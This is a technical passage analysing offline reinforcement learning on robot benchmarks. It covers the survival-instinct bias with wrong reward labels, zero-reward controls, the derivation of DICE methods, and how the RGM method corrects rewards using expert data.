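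Ĵ* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of the three trained policies. If we use scores instead of returns and take 100 as the best score, the formula gives 11.8 for hopper medium, 1.9 for hopper medium-replay and 1.7 for halfcheetah medium with ATAC's results. The formula's estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. For walker medium, it is 3.7 with ATAC and 1.0 with CQL.

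In Meta-World, Li, Misra and colleagues partly created the bias themselves. Episodes normally last 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, but the researchers ended each episode at success and marked the goal as a terminal state, which the algorithm treats as lasting forever. They shifted the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, so negated labels reward the arm for every step before it finishes. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts with negated labels, against 82 per cent with true labels and 58 per cent for cloning. On a drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts with zero labels, against 88 per cent for cloning.

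### Removing the falls

In the wrong-label runs, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted the terminal transitions from the hopper and walker data, meaning the steps on which the robot falls. Otherwise a policy could stay within the data by falling over. They also trained four of the algorithms on true labels with the falls deleted, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. These are averages over eight datasets, the four main kinds for each of the two robots:

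| Algorithm | True labels | True labels, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 72.6 | 73.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| PSPI | 75.1 | 74.4 | 56.3 | 58.4 | 56.2 |
| IQL | 61.2 | 24.7 | 39.2 | 33.8 | 36.6 |
| CQL | 65.7 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.0 | not run | 58.5 | 59.4 | 60.2 |

Cloning averages 41.1 on the same datasets. Deleting the falls barely changes the average scores of ATAC and PSPI, so their losses with wrong labels come from the labels. IQL and CQL lose 36 and 53 points from the deletion alone, even with correct labels. Li, Misra and colleagues suggest that value learning becomes less stable without terminal signals. They also remark that CQL with wrong rewards fails almost completely on the walker. But once the falls are deleted, CQL scores 2.0 on walker medium with zero labels and 2.1 with true labels, so its failure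 there is very little evidence of sensitivity to rewards.

The deletion also helps reconcile this study with the heavy losses in the RGM paper. If Li and colleagues left the falls in that paper's data, their flipped labels favoured falling early. With the falls deleted, a robot about to fall is moving toward states missing from the data, which pessimistic algorithms penalise. On hopper medium with all signs flipped, CQL scored 11.2 in the RGM paper and 89.0 in the survival study, while IQL scored 35.5 and 63.0 respectively.

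That explanation can't apply to the halfcheetah, which has no terminal transitions. On its medium dataset with negated rewards, the two studies report similar scores for IQL (35.4 and 34.7) but very different ones for CQL (4.1 and 42.7). The difference is most likely due to the strength of pessimism. Li, Misra and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset and each kind of label. For CQL on this dataset, they chose a coefficient of 0.1 with true rewards and 100 with negated ones, and at 100 CQL does little more than imitate the data.

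The two studies mostly agree on varied data. When reward signs were flipped on hopper medium-replay, neither IQL nor CQL scored above 6 in either study. TD3+BC's losses can't be checked this way because the survival study has no results for it.

### The zero-reward control

If an algorithm scores 94 without any reward information, a score of 90 with corrected rewards is no evidence that the correction worked. A correction method should therefore beat the same algorithm trained on zero rewards, with the same data and the same treatment of terminal transitions. Cloning is too weak a baseline to replace this comparison, since it scores 41 points below zero-reward ATAC on hopper medium. The main comparison in the RGM paper includes cloning but no zero-reward run.

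The control's results should be read cautiously because Li, Misra and colleagues tried up to four settings of pessimism for each dataset and label, and kept whichever scored best under the true reward. Someone without the true reward could not have made that choice, so 94.0 is an optimistic estimate of how well zero labels work in practice. The selection was also unreliable because it relied on only two trial runs. For example, PSPI with random labels on hopper medium-expert averaged 101.1 in tuning but 58.8 in the ten final runs. A fair comparison would tune the correction method and its control in the same way, preferably without access to true returns.

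The idea of such a control is older than the survival study. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained policies on 17 D4RL datasets with true rewards, with zeros, and with every label set to the dataset's average reward. An early version of their work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), already reported that uninformative rewards often did as well as true ones. Their printed results use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. They measured how much the true reward mattered by

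(true − best uninformed) / (true − worst uninformed),

counting negative values as zero. The "uninformed" returns are those of the zero-reward policy, the average-reward policy and a random policy. The loss was 87 per cent in a small maze, where the recorded agent had wandered between random goals and only the reward identified the right one. It was 2.5 per cent on halfcheetah medium and zero on hopper medium. Shin and colleagues kept the five datasets with losses of about 20 per cent or more for their main tests of learned rewards.

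A small loss from wrong rewards can come from the dataset or from an algorithm that makes little use of rewards. Shin and colleagues show that AWR reduces to behavior cloning when all rewards are zero, and on halfcheetah medium it gained almost nothing over cloning even with the true rewards. On the same dataset, ATAC scored eight points higher with true rewards than with zero rewards. So AWR's small loss there is partly due to the algorithm. The same applies to the Decision Transformer, whose scores barely change with the reward labels.

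Setting every reward to zero is also a cleaner control than setting every reward to the average. When episodes can end early, a positive constant rewards the robot for each step it survives. In Shin and colleagues' results, the average reward beat zero on all five hopper datasets, but neither was consistently better on the halfcheetah, whose episodes cannot end early from a fall.

Later researchers have used these findings to choose their datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes checking each dataset with zero, random and negated rewards, on the grounds that a dataset on which wrong rewards work well is unsuitable for testing learned ones. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets from which offline algorithms cannot learn when rewards are random or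 constant, and cites the survival instinct as the reason for this choice. Neither paper replicates the original experiment. D4RL's locomotion data remain in use for testing learned rewards, for example in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which gives the score of IQL with true rewards as a reference. That score shows how well IQL could perform with an accurate reward, and a zero-reward run would show how much of that performance is possible without reward information. The 2026 finding that reward models of differing accuracy led to similar policies on D4RL is what one would expect if much of the performance comes from the data rather than the reward.

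The bias can also lead to behaviour that people don't want. If all the behaviour in the data is undesirable in some respect, a pessimistic learner will stay close to that behaviour even when the reward labels are right. Li, Misra and colleagues give social prejudice in recorded decisions as an example, and warn that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily remove that prejudice.

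## Finding a cautious policy for a given reward

RGM's form of pessimism has a useful by-product. After finding a cautious policy, the learner can calculate how often that policy would visit each recorded state-action pair, without running it, and the outer problem needs those frequencies. The inner problem takes a reward r̂ as given, right or wrong, and looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r̂(s, a)] under d^π, minus α · D_f(d^π‖d^D).

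Li and colleagues rewrite this problem until it no longer needs samples from d^π.

### From policies to visits

They first treat the visitation distribution d itself as the unknown. Most tables of non-negative numbers are not the visits of any policy, so d has to satisfy the Bellman flow constraint in every state s:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ T(s|s̄, ā) d(s̄, ā),

where the second sum runs over all pairs (s̄, ā) that might come just before s. The left side is the total weight of visits to s. The right side counts the ways of getting there, either by starting in s or by moving into it. A non-negative d that satisfies the constraint belongs to one policy, π(a|s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, ·), at least in the states that policy visits.

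Solving for d instead of π makes the problem convex. The problem is awkward in terms of π because the effect of changing one action probability depends on how often the policy reaches that state, which in turn depends on the rest of the policy. In terms of d, the expected reward is linear and the divergence is convex, so every local maximum is a global one. But the constraint still contains the transition probabilities T, which the learner does not know.

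The next step replaces the constraint with a price. Give each state a number V(s), called a Lagrange multiplier, and add V(s) times the right side of the constraint minus the left. For a legitimate d the added terms are zero. For any other d, some choice of V makes the total as low as one likes, so an opponent who minimises over V forces d to be legitimate. Collecting everything that multiplies d(s, a) gives

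min over V, max over d ≥ 0, of (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + E_d[A(s, a)] − α · D_f(d‖d^D),

with A(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ TV(s, a) − V(s).

Here s₀ is a starting state and TV(s, a) is the average of V over the states that follow (s, a). A is an advantage, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to, minus the value of the state where it was taken. The transition probabilities now matter only through which states follow a given pair, and the dataset records those states.

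The minimum over V can be put first under Slater's condition, which requires a convex problem and at least one strictly feasible solution. Li and colleagues assume that some legitimate d visits every state, and call this mild because it holds whenever every state is reachable from the start. But some policy must also be able to stay on recorded pairs forever, because the KL and chi-squared penalties are infinite for a policy that visits any pair missing from the data. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021), which solves the same problem for a trusted reward, assumes that d^D is positive everywhere. In a million transitions of a robot with continuous joint angles, hardly any pair occurs twice, so the condition holds only loosely, in that a neural network treats similar pairs alike.

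### A minimisation that uses recorded data

Let x(s, a) = d(s, a)/d^D(s, a) be the ratio of the policy's visits to the dataset's. Both terms containing d become averages over the dataset:

E[x · A − α f(x)] under d^D.

With the flow constraint gone, nothing ties one pair's x to another's, so the best x can be found pair by pair. Write y = A/α. The largest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0 is, by definition, the Fenchel conjugate of f, written f*(y). The inner problem becomes

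min over V of (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + α E[f*((r̂ + γTV − V)/α)] under d^D.

The learner can estimate this from starting states and recorded transitions, without information about which policies produced them. It also takes no maximum over unrecorded actions, the step that causes errors in ordinary value learning offline. Lee and colleagues prove that the objective is convex in V. This guarantee applies when V is a table of values, but it does not extend to the weights of a neural network.

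Under this formula, potential-based shaping has no effect on the cautious policy, because replacing V with V − Φ cancels the added terms and leaves every advantage unchanged. Rescaling the rewards does change the policy, which depends only on the ratio r̂/α, so doubling every reward is the same as halving α. Li and colleagues therefore standardise the given labels to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but still use values of α from 0.3 to 4 on different tasks.

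The survival instinct also arises here. Suppose a state appears in the data only as the end of a transition, with no recorded action taken from it. Lowering V at that state can only lower the objective, so if V is stored in an exact table, the minimisation lowers V there until the state-action pairs leading to that state get no weight. The lava square in the grid world of Li, Misra and colleagues was such a state.

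### Reading off the visits, then cloning

Each x in the derivation was the one that maximised xy − f(x). A standard property of the conjugate is that this maximiser equals its derivative, f*′(y). At the minimising V, written V*, it follows that

d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a) = f*′((r̂ + γTV* − V*)/α).

RGM relies on this identity. One can check it by differentiating the objective with respect to V(s) and setting the result to zero, which gives the Bellman flow constraint again, with d^D · f*′ in place of d. The identity is guaranteed only once V minimizes the objective. Before then, the right-hand side need not be the visits of any policy.

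The ratio gives the policy as well. Li and colleagues train a network by weighted behaviour cloning, which maximises

E[x(s, a) · log π(a|s)] under d^D.

The policy is trained by ordinary cloning, except that each recorded action counts x times. If a state has two equally common actions with weights 3 and 1, the trained policy picks the first action 75% of the time. When the policy is represented as an exact table, this reproduces the cautious policy. Li and colleagues could have passed the corrected reward to another offline algorithm instead, but that would have required a further round of estimating values and improving a policy.

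*An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness of this way of extracting a policy. The network usually outputs a bell curve (a Gaussian) over actions. If two separate actions have high weights, the curve stretches to cover both, and its centre may fall on a bad action between them. *REG* (ICML 2026) adds a direct policy gradient, after removing its component along the cloning gradient. Its abstract reports D4RL results on a par with the best Gaussian and diffusion-based methods.

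Still, cloning works well when the weights are good. In a preliminary experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish an additional expert dataset from the main data and used its output as cloning weights. The resulting policies outperformed strong offline algorithms on average across several D4RL domains. The experiment shows how much good weights can help, but an ordinary offline learner has no such expert dataset.

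### The KL and chi-squared versions

With the KL divergence, f(x) = x log x, and the best x solves log x + 1 = y. The conjugate and its derivative are then both e^(y−1). At α = 0.5, the setting for most of the D4RL runs, an advantage of 5 gives a ratio of about 8,100, and an advantage of 10 gives about 180 million. A few transitions with overestimated advantages can therefore dominate a batch. *AlberDICE* (2023) reports the same problem in a method for several cooperating agents, where it often causes exploding gradients.

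Both methods use the same repair. The flow constraint already forces d to sum to 1, so building that fact into the conjugate changes nothing at the optimum, but it turns the objective into

(1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + α log E[exp(A/α)] under d^D.

The ratio becomes exp(A/α) divided by its average over the dataset. The gradient now weights each transition by its share of the total, so no weight can exceed 1. The weights can still be very unequal. At α = 0.5, two transitions whose advantages differ by 5 have weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000. The new form also leaves the level of V undetermined, since adding a constant to every V(s) raises the first term exactly as much as it lowers the second. The outer objective still contains an exponential, which Li and colleagues cap at 100.

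For the chi-squared version, f(x) = ½(x − 1)². Setting the derivative of xy − f(x) to zero gives x = y + 1. Visits can't be negative, so if y is below −1 the best choice is x = 0. Putting these back in gives

f*(y) = ½ max(0, y + 1)² − ½, and f*′(y) = max(0, y + 1).

Li and colleagues print the derivative correctly but write the conjugate as ½(y + 1)², omitting a −½ and the maximum. The missing −½ is harmless, but without the maximum the parabola rises again below −1, where its slope would mean negative visits. Their printed objective for V instead contains only ½y², which belongs to a slightly different f whose ratio is y rather than y + 1. Minimising this objective and then applying the printed ratio would, where no weight is clipped, make every weight too large by 1, which in effect mixes plain cloning of the dataset into the policy.

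The chi-squared ratio grows linearly, so it does not explode. But where y is below −1, its slope is zero, and the transition contributes nothing to the gradient. Li and colleagues warn that this can slow learning or make it fail. They choose the divergence by watching the policy's loss early in training, a rule from SMODICE, an earlier imitation method. They used chi-squared for the two robot-arm tasks and KL for all the others.

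### Two actions, right and wrong rewards

In a simple example, a robot has one state and two actions, A and B, both of which lead back to the same state. Action A makes up 80 per cent of the actions in the dataset, while the expert takes B 90 per cent of the time. The true reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, but the labels swap these values. The example uses the KL version with α = 1.

With a single state, the flow constraint only requires the two visit frequencies to add up to 1, so, as in the left–right example, each action's probability is proportional to its share of the data times e^r̂. Under the wrong labels, this product is 0.8 × e = 2.175 for A and 0.2 for B, so the policy takes A 91.6 per cent of the time. The visit ratios, which serve as the cloning weights, are 1.145 for A and 0.421 for B. The original maximisation and the rewritten minimisation both give 0.865, as strong duality guarantees.

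| Reward for A, B | Policy takes A | Policy takes B | Reward gap (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (labels) | 91.6% | 8.4% | 1.83 |
| 0, 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 1.36 |
| 0, 1 (true reward) | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.74 |

With the true reward, the cautious policy still takes the worse action more often than the better one, B. It takes B 2.02 times as often as the dataset does, while the expert takes B 4.5 times as often as the dataset. So pessimism alone leaves a reward gap of 0.74 even when every label is right.

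Lowering α makes the policy less cautious and more reliant on the reward, which is a poor idea when the reward is in doubt. With the true reward, an α of about 0.28 would make the policy match the expert exactly. With the wrong labels, the same α would raise the share of A from 91.6 to 99.3 per cent.

The chi-squared formulas can also be tested on this example. With the true reward and α = 1, the policy from the correct formulas takes B 36 per cent of the time. Combining the printed objective with the printed ratio gives 28 per cent, halfway between the correct figure and the dataset's 20 per cent.

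### The DICE family

RGM solves its inner problem with a DICE ("distribution correction estimation") method. These methods estimate the ratio of how often a policy visits each state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the dataset.

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, wanted to evaluate a given policy from old data. If one knows the ratio, one can multiply each recorded reward by it and average, which gives the policy's expected reward. To find the ratio, they minimise over a function ν(s, a):

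½ E[(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′))²] under d^D, minus (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)],

where the policy under evaluation picks a₀ and a′, and the average over s′ and a′ is taken inside the square. No reward appears. The first term alone would make ν zero everywhere, and the second pulls it up at the start. At the minimum, the leftover difference inside the square equals the visit ratio. In the simplest case, with one state and one action, call that difference z. The objective is then ½z² − z, and its minimum is at z = 1, which is right because policy and data coincide. The method assumes that the policy never visits a pair missing from the data.

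*AlgaeDICE* (Nachum, Dai and colleagues, 2019) moved from evaluating a policy to improving one. Its objective is the same as RGM's, expected reward minus α times an f-divergence. It places a flow constraint on every state-action pair, which keeps the policy in the problem, so training alternates between the policy and ν and needs actions sampled from the current policy. Lee and colleagues place the constraint only on states, which removes the policy from the problem and leaves a single minimisation over one function of the state. RGM's inner problem is the same as theirs when the reward is fixed.

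The simplification reintroduces a bias that both 2019 papers avoided. TV(s, a) is an average over possible next states inside the convex function f*, but the dataset usually contains only one next state for each state-action pair. Suppose an action leads to y = 1 or y = −1 with equal probability, so that the correct value of y is 0. In the exponential KL version, averaging the weights of the two outcomes gives a result 54 per cent too high. The outcome y = 1 also gets 7.4 times the weight of y = −1, although the action was the same. The 2019 methods remove the bias by training an additional function, but this makes the optimisation harder because it nests a maximum inside a minimum. D4RL's locomotion tasks are deterministic, so one next state is enough there. RGM's results on those tasks are therefore little evidence of how it would handle random transitions.

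### Stability, and ratios that are no longer visits

These methods have not been very competitive on large problems. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write that OptiDICE performs worse than other value-based algorithms when states and actions are continuous. Xu and colleagues attribute this to slow convergence and conflicting gradients. The objective contains γV(s′) − V(s), and training adjusts the network through both terms. The simulated walker moves for only 0.008 seconds between s and s′, so the network receives nearly identical inputs for the two states, and the adjustments largely cancel.

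The popular remedy, a semi-gradient update, trains a second network Q(s, a) to predict r̂ + γV(s′), then holds Q fixed and minimises

E[V(s) + α f*((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)] under d^D.

This is steadier, and since Q averages over next states, it also removes the bias from having only one next state. But it solves a different problem, because setting the derivative with respect to V(s) to zero now requires the weights in each state to average 1 over the recorded actions, and the inflow from earlier states no longer appears in the equation. Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both prove that the result is the ratio of action probabilities, π(a|s) divided by the behaviour policy's probability, rather than the ratio of visits. In a state that a good policy never enters, the visit ratio is 0 for every action, but the action ratios still average 1.

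The switch can even help cloning. With the chi-squared divergence, the full method can give zero weight to every action in some recorded states, so the clone learns nothing about what to do there. Kim and colleagues prove that their semi-gradient version never does this, which they suggest is one reason for the better scores. On small random problems with well-tuned settings, they found no significant difference in performance between the approaches.

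Switching to a semi-gradient update causes errors in methods that need the visits themselves. Kim and colleagues used the action ratios to estimate the returns of trained policies on D4RL, then repeated the estimates after a further optimisation that recovers the visit ratios. The root-mean-square error fell from 90.6 to 20.7 on the hopper, from 87.6 to 26.4 on the halfcheetah and from 111.6 to 9.2 on the walker. RGM also needs the visits, because its outer problem compares them with the expert's, so using a semi-gradient update without the recovery step would make it match the wrong quantity. ODICE, a compromise that makes the two gradients orthogonal, does not give the visit ratios either. Kim and colleagues find that its weights fall somewhere between the two ratios.

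The semi-gradient has its own instability, because Q learns from V and V from Q. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) study this general kind of value learning in *AdamO* and argue that the optimiser can itself cause a collapse, in which the value estimates become extreme. They modify Adam, which RGM also uses, and report better stability and returns with a range of offline algorithms. They analyse learning from bootstrapped targets, so their result applies more directly to the semi-gradient variants than to RGM's own minimisation.

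Even a perfectly estimated visit ratio describes a policy kept close to the data, as the two-action example showed. Xu and colleagues call this the regularisation barrier. Their method, IDRL, recovers the visit ratios, deletes every transition with zero weight, and solves the problem again on the rest. They prove that the value of the remaining data never falls from one round to the next, which lowering α does not guarantee. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, IDRL averaged 90.8, against 73.2 with a single round and 56.8 when they filtered by action ratios.

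Those figures are stronger evidence for the repeated filtering than for the corrected ratio. The single-round version already uses the correct ratio, yet IQL and SQL, two methods with action-level penalties, average 77.8 and 83.2 on the same nine datasets, according to the scores Xu and colleagues list. The 56.8 also comes from a harsh test of action ratios, because deleting transitions by that measure breaks trajectories into fragments, and the values of the missing pieces are overestimated. IDRL overcomes the barrier by changing the dataset and trusting the reward, whereas RGM changes only the reward.

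## Correcting the reward from expert data

RGM adds a learned number to every reward label. The corrected reward is

r̂(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + Δr(s, a, r̃),

where r̃ is the label in the dataset and Δr is the reward correction. A small neural network produces Δr from the state, the action and the label itself. Li and colleagues keep the label in the sum so that the learner can use whatever is right in it. The outer problem then chooses Δr to make the reward gap as small as possible, with the expert's visitation distribution d^E in place of the unknown d*:

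min over Δr of D_f(d^π̂ ‖ d^E).

Each candidate Δr gives a different reward, and so a different cautious policy and a different d^π̂.

### The gap as an average over recorded data

The inner problem already supplies the ratio of the cautious policy's visits to the dataset's. Call that ratio g, and call the same ratio for the expert w:

g = d^π̂/d^D = f*′((r̂ + γTV* − V*)/α), and w = d^E/d^D.

The gap is the average of f(d^π̂/d^E) under d^E, and d^π̂/d^E is g/w. Averaging over the dataset instead of the expert's visits brings in a factor of w, so

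D_f(d^π̂ ‖ d^E) = E[w · f(g/w)] under d^D.

The expression inside the average is g · (log g − log w) with the KL divergence and ½(g − w)²/w with the chi-squared version.

The two-action example provides a check. Action A makes up 80 per cent of the dataset, the expert takes B 90 per cent of the time, and the labels wrongly reward A. The cautious policy's ratios are 1.145 for A and 0.421 for B, while the expert's are 0.125 and 4.5. The average is 0.8 × 1.145 × log(1.145/0.125) + 0.2 × 0.421 × log(0.421/4.5) = 1.83, the same reward gap as before.

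If the expert never visits some recorded pair, w is zero there, and both versions of the formula become infinite if g is positive. In the KL version, g is an exponential, so it is always positive. The exact KL gap is therefore infinite for any dataset that contains behaviour the expert would never show, whatever the correction. RGM can still train on this objective because its estimate of w never reaches zero.

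### Estimating the density ratio with a discriminator

In a small grid world, w can come from counting: divide a pair's share of the expert data by its share of the dataset. Counting fails for the simulated robots, whose state-action pairs hardly ever recur. Li and colleagues instead train a discriminator, a network h(s, a) that estimates the probability that a pair came from the dataset rather than from the expert. It should maximise

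E[log h(s, a)] under d^D + E[log(1 − h(s, a))] under d^E.

At a single pair, this means maximising d^D log h + d^E log(1 − h). Setting the derivative to zero gives h* = d^D/(d^D + d^E), and rearranging gives w = 1/h* − 1. For action A in the example, h* is 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 and w is 0.125. For B, h* is 0.2/1.1 = 0.182 and w is 4.5.

Li and colleagues write this loss as a minimisation. That must be a mistake, because minimising it would push h towards 0 on the dataset and towards 1 on the expert data, and the loss would fall without limit. The optimum they state is the solution to the maximisation. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SMODICE, contains the same mistake.

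The ratio w also requires coverage, meaning that the dataset must contain every pair the expert visits. Otherwise, computing w would involve dividing by zero. RGM ensures coverage by adding the expert trajectory to the dataset before training. If 1,000 expert steps are added to a million others, a pair that occurs only in the expert data gets a ratio of 1,001 instead of infinity.

This secures coverage only formally. A network trained on one trajectory may learn to recognise those particular 1,000 steps and classify everything else as non-expert, including good transitions from the dataset. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, warn that density ratios are hard to learn from limited data with little overlap, and that the errors carry over into the policy. They tested SMODICE, which also relies on a discriminator, on a million random halfcheetah transitions mixed with expert trajectories.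 It scored 80.2 with 200 expert trajectories and 2.3 with 30, while their own method, ReCOIL, scored 80.2 and 76.9. ReCOIL needs no discriminator because it mixes the dataset into both the policy's visits and the expert's before comparing them. On the walker with 30 expert trajectories, however, SMODICE did better, scoring 107.2 to ReCOIL's 83.2.

### The exact solution leaves out the labels

If w is exact, the dataset covers the expert, and the correction can take any value at any pair, then the reward that solves the outer problem follows from the visit-ratio identity.

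The gap is zero when g = w at every recorded pair. Since f*′ is the inverse of f′, this means

(r̂ + γTV − V)/α = f′(w),

and therefore

r̂ = α f′(d^E/d^D) + V − γTV.

For the KL divergence, f′(w) = log w + 1, so the corrected reward is α log(d^E/d^D) plus a constant and the terms in V. For the chi-squared version, f′(w) = w − 1.

V can be any function of the state, because solving the inner problem with the r̂ built from it always gives the expert's visits. A function V solves the inner problem if d^D · f*′ satisfies the Bellman flow constraint. With this r̂, d^D · f*′ equals the expert's visits d^E by construction, and these satisfy the constraint because a real policy produced them. Choosing a different V only changes the shaping term V − γTV, which has no effect on the cautious policy.

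Similar results exist for policies trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the choice of action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for any chosen value function, exactly one reward produces a given policy with that value function. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes these rewards as a multiple of log π(a|s) plus a shaping term. In RGM, log(d^E/d^D) takes the place of log π(a|s) because the penalty applies to visits and not only to actions.

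State-action pairs that the expert never visits should get zero weight. With the chi-squared divergence, any sufficiently low reward achieves this, because g is clipped at zero. With the KL divergence, the reward would have to be minus infinity, so in practice a learner can approach the exact solution but not reach it.

The original label r̃ appears nowhere in the formula for r̂. Solving for the correction gives

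Δr = α f′(d^E/d^D) + V − γTV − r̃,

which subtracts the label whatever it was. True, flipped, random and zero labels all lead to the same corrected rewards, apart from shaping, and to the same policy, a copy of the expert. The subtraction is easy for the network to learn because the label is one of its inputs. It can cancel even random sign flips, which a correction based on the state and action alone could not predict.

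Policy extraction also simplifies in the ideal case where g = w. RGM's weighted cloning then maximises E[log π(a|s)] under d^E, which is the same objective as behaviour cloning of the expert, reached much less directly. In practice the two methods differ because an estimated w also gives weight to dataset transitions that resemble the expert's. The inner problem then pushes the weights towards a visitation distribution that some policy could produce.

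The README for Li and colleagues' RGM code describes the method as a hybrid of offline reinforcement learning and offline imitation learning. In their paper, they criticise imitation methods because these "only try to imitate the expert". But an exact solution to RGM's outer problem would also only imitate the expert, so any further benefit from the reward labels must come from not reaching that optimum.

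### The same reward in earlier imitation methods

*Dual RL* reaches the same reward from the opposite direction. Sikchi and colleagues start with imitation and split the KL divergence from the expert into two parts:

−D_KL(d ‖ d^E) = E[log(d^E/d^D)] under d, minus D_KL(d ‖ d^D).

The right-hand side is RGM's inner problem with α = 1 and a reward of log(d^E/d^D). This reward is the KL solution above with V = 0, up to a constant. Multiplying through by α gives the general case. Copying an expert is therefore a cautious reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the log density ratio. The split requires the same coverage assumption.

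Two earlier methods use rewards of this kind. One is *DemoDICE* (2022), by Kim, Seo and colleagues, which combines expert demonstrations with a larger set of imperfect ones. According to *CEIL* (2023), DemoDICE minimises the KL divergence from the expert plus a multiple β of the divergence from the imperfect data. Splitting this objective in the same way gives a reward of log(d^E/d^D) and a penalty of strength 1 + β. The learned policy therefore lies between the data and the expert. In the two-action example with β = 1, it would take B 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the data and 90 per cent for the expert.

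SMODICE uses the reward log(d^E(s)/d^D(s)), which compares how often the expert and the dataset visit each state. The reward doesn't depend on the expert's actions, so SMODICE can learn from demonstrations that don't record them. Ma and colleagues show that its objective is an upper bound on the divergence between the learned policy's and the expert's state distributions. The two-action example has only one state, so the reward is zero for both actions and SMODICE would leave the policy at the dataset's 20 per cent. With several states, it can infer good actions from the states they lead to.

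Neither method uses task rewards. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026), which builds on DemoDICE, trains a discriminator to get a pseudo-reward, updates a value network, and trains a policy by weighted behaviour cloning. RGM has the same three components and adds the correction network. If that network had unlimited freedom and training time, it would learn a reward that the discriminator could have supplied directly.

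### Correcting the two-action example

With α = 1, the cautious policy in the two-action example matches the expert when

0.8 e^r̂(A) / 0.2 e^r̂(B) = 0.1/0.9,

so r̂(A) − r̂(B) must be −log 36, or about −3.58. The wrong labels give a difference of +1, so the correction has to shift it by −4.58. It could, for example, subtract 2.29 from A and add 2.29 to B. The true reward gives a difference of −1, so even correct labels need a shift of −2.58 to overcome the pull of the data.

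How much the labels matter depends on how large a correction the learner may make. The table gives the share of B after the best possible correction, when each correction can be at most the stated limit in either direction.

| Limit on each correction | Wrong labels (1, 0) | Zero labels (0, 0) | True labels (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 20.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 64.9% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
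| 3 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

With the correction limited to 1, the wrong labels can do no better than the true reward did without correction. With a limit of 3, as Li and colleagues use, all three sets of labels give the expert's policy. Labels therefore affect the result only when the correction is too small to override them, and a limit that lets good labels improve the policy also lets bad ones worsen it.

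The necessary difference grows with α. At α = 4, the highest value in RGM's experiments, it would be −14.3. A correction limited to 3 would then raise B to only 47 per cent under the wrong labels. This limit is less restrictive in longer tasks, where small differences in reward add up.

Li and colleagues train a further approximation of the KL objective. In the exact log g, they replace the logarithm of a sum over all recorded pairs with the largest value of advantage/α in the batch. They also drop the normalising factor from g. This factor changes with the correction, so the new objective can have a different minimum. In the two-action example with wrong labels, α = 1 and a limit of 3, the new objective puts B at 84 per cent instead of 90. It still moves the policy most of the way to the expert, but it does not exactly minimise the reward gap.

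### Evidence that training stops short

The correction is kept from erasing the labels by two things besides the limit on its size. The correction network learns far more slowly than the value network, so training can end while part of the original label remains. The discriminator and the correction are also smooth functions fitted to limited data, so they cannot match an exact density ratio that jumps from zero to a large number between neighbouring pairs.

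Li and colleagues tracked the correction during training on the hopper's medium-replay data. At first it barely separated expert from non-expert transitions, but after a few training steps it rewarded expert transitions and penalised the others. They also measured the difference between the average corrected reward on expert data and on other data, for labels of different quality. True labels widened this difference, and incorrect ones could narrow it.

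At the exact optimum, the labels would have almost no effect on that difference. By the Bellman flow constraint, the average of V − γTV is the same under the visits of any policy with the same starting states, so shaping raises both averages equally. The rest of the corrected reward depends only on α and the density ratio. (RGM samples transitions without discounting, so the cancellation is approximate.)

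Li and colleagues report that the correction, taken by itself, also separated expert from non-expert data more when the labels were better. True labels should leave less to correct, because they already favour the expert. RGM evidently stopped some way from the exact solution in these runs, so the labels could still influence the policy.

Smoothness can also help. In another of their experiments, an agent moves along a line from 0 to 3 in steps of at most 0.5 and has to reach the far end as fast as possible. The expert always moves by 0.5, so its single trajectory contains only seven positions. The dataset has 1,000 random trajectories, mostly near the start, and the reward label is 10 at the destination and 0 elsewhere. At every position, including those between the expert's seven, the learned reward was higher for actions closer to 0.5.

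An exact density ratio would be zero at the positions in between, so it would not favour any action there. The networks filled the gaps by interpolation, which is easy in this case because the best action is the same everywhere.

### Fire marks in a grid world

The clearest demonstration of RGM keeping useful labels is an experiment on an 8×8 grid. The expert data consisted of one path from the start to the goal, and the dataset contained 1,000 trajectories from a completely random policy. Li and colleagues tried two sets of reward labels. The first gave 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The second also gave −10 on squares marked as fire, only some of which were dangerous.

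With the sparse labels, RGM learned rewards that guided an agent along the expert's path and also guided it sensibly from squares off that path. From most squares, the agent could reach the goal by repeatedly taking the action with the highest immediate reward. With the fire labels, RGM removed the false penalties that conflicted with the expert's behaviour, and the learned rewards still steered the agent away from the real fires.

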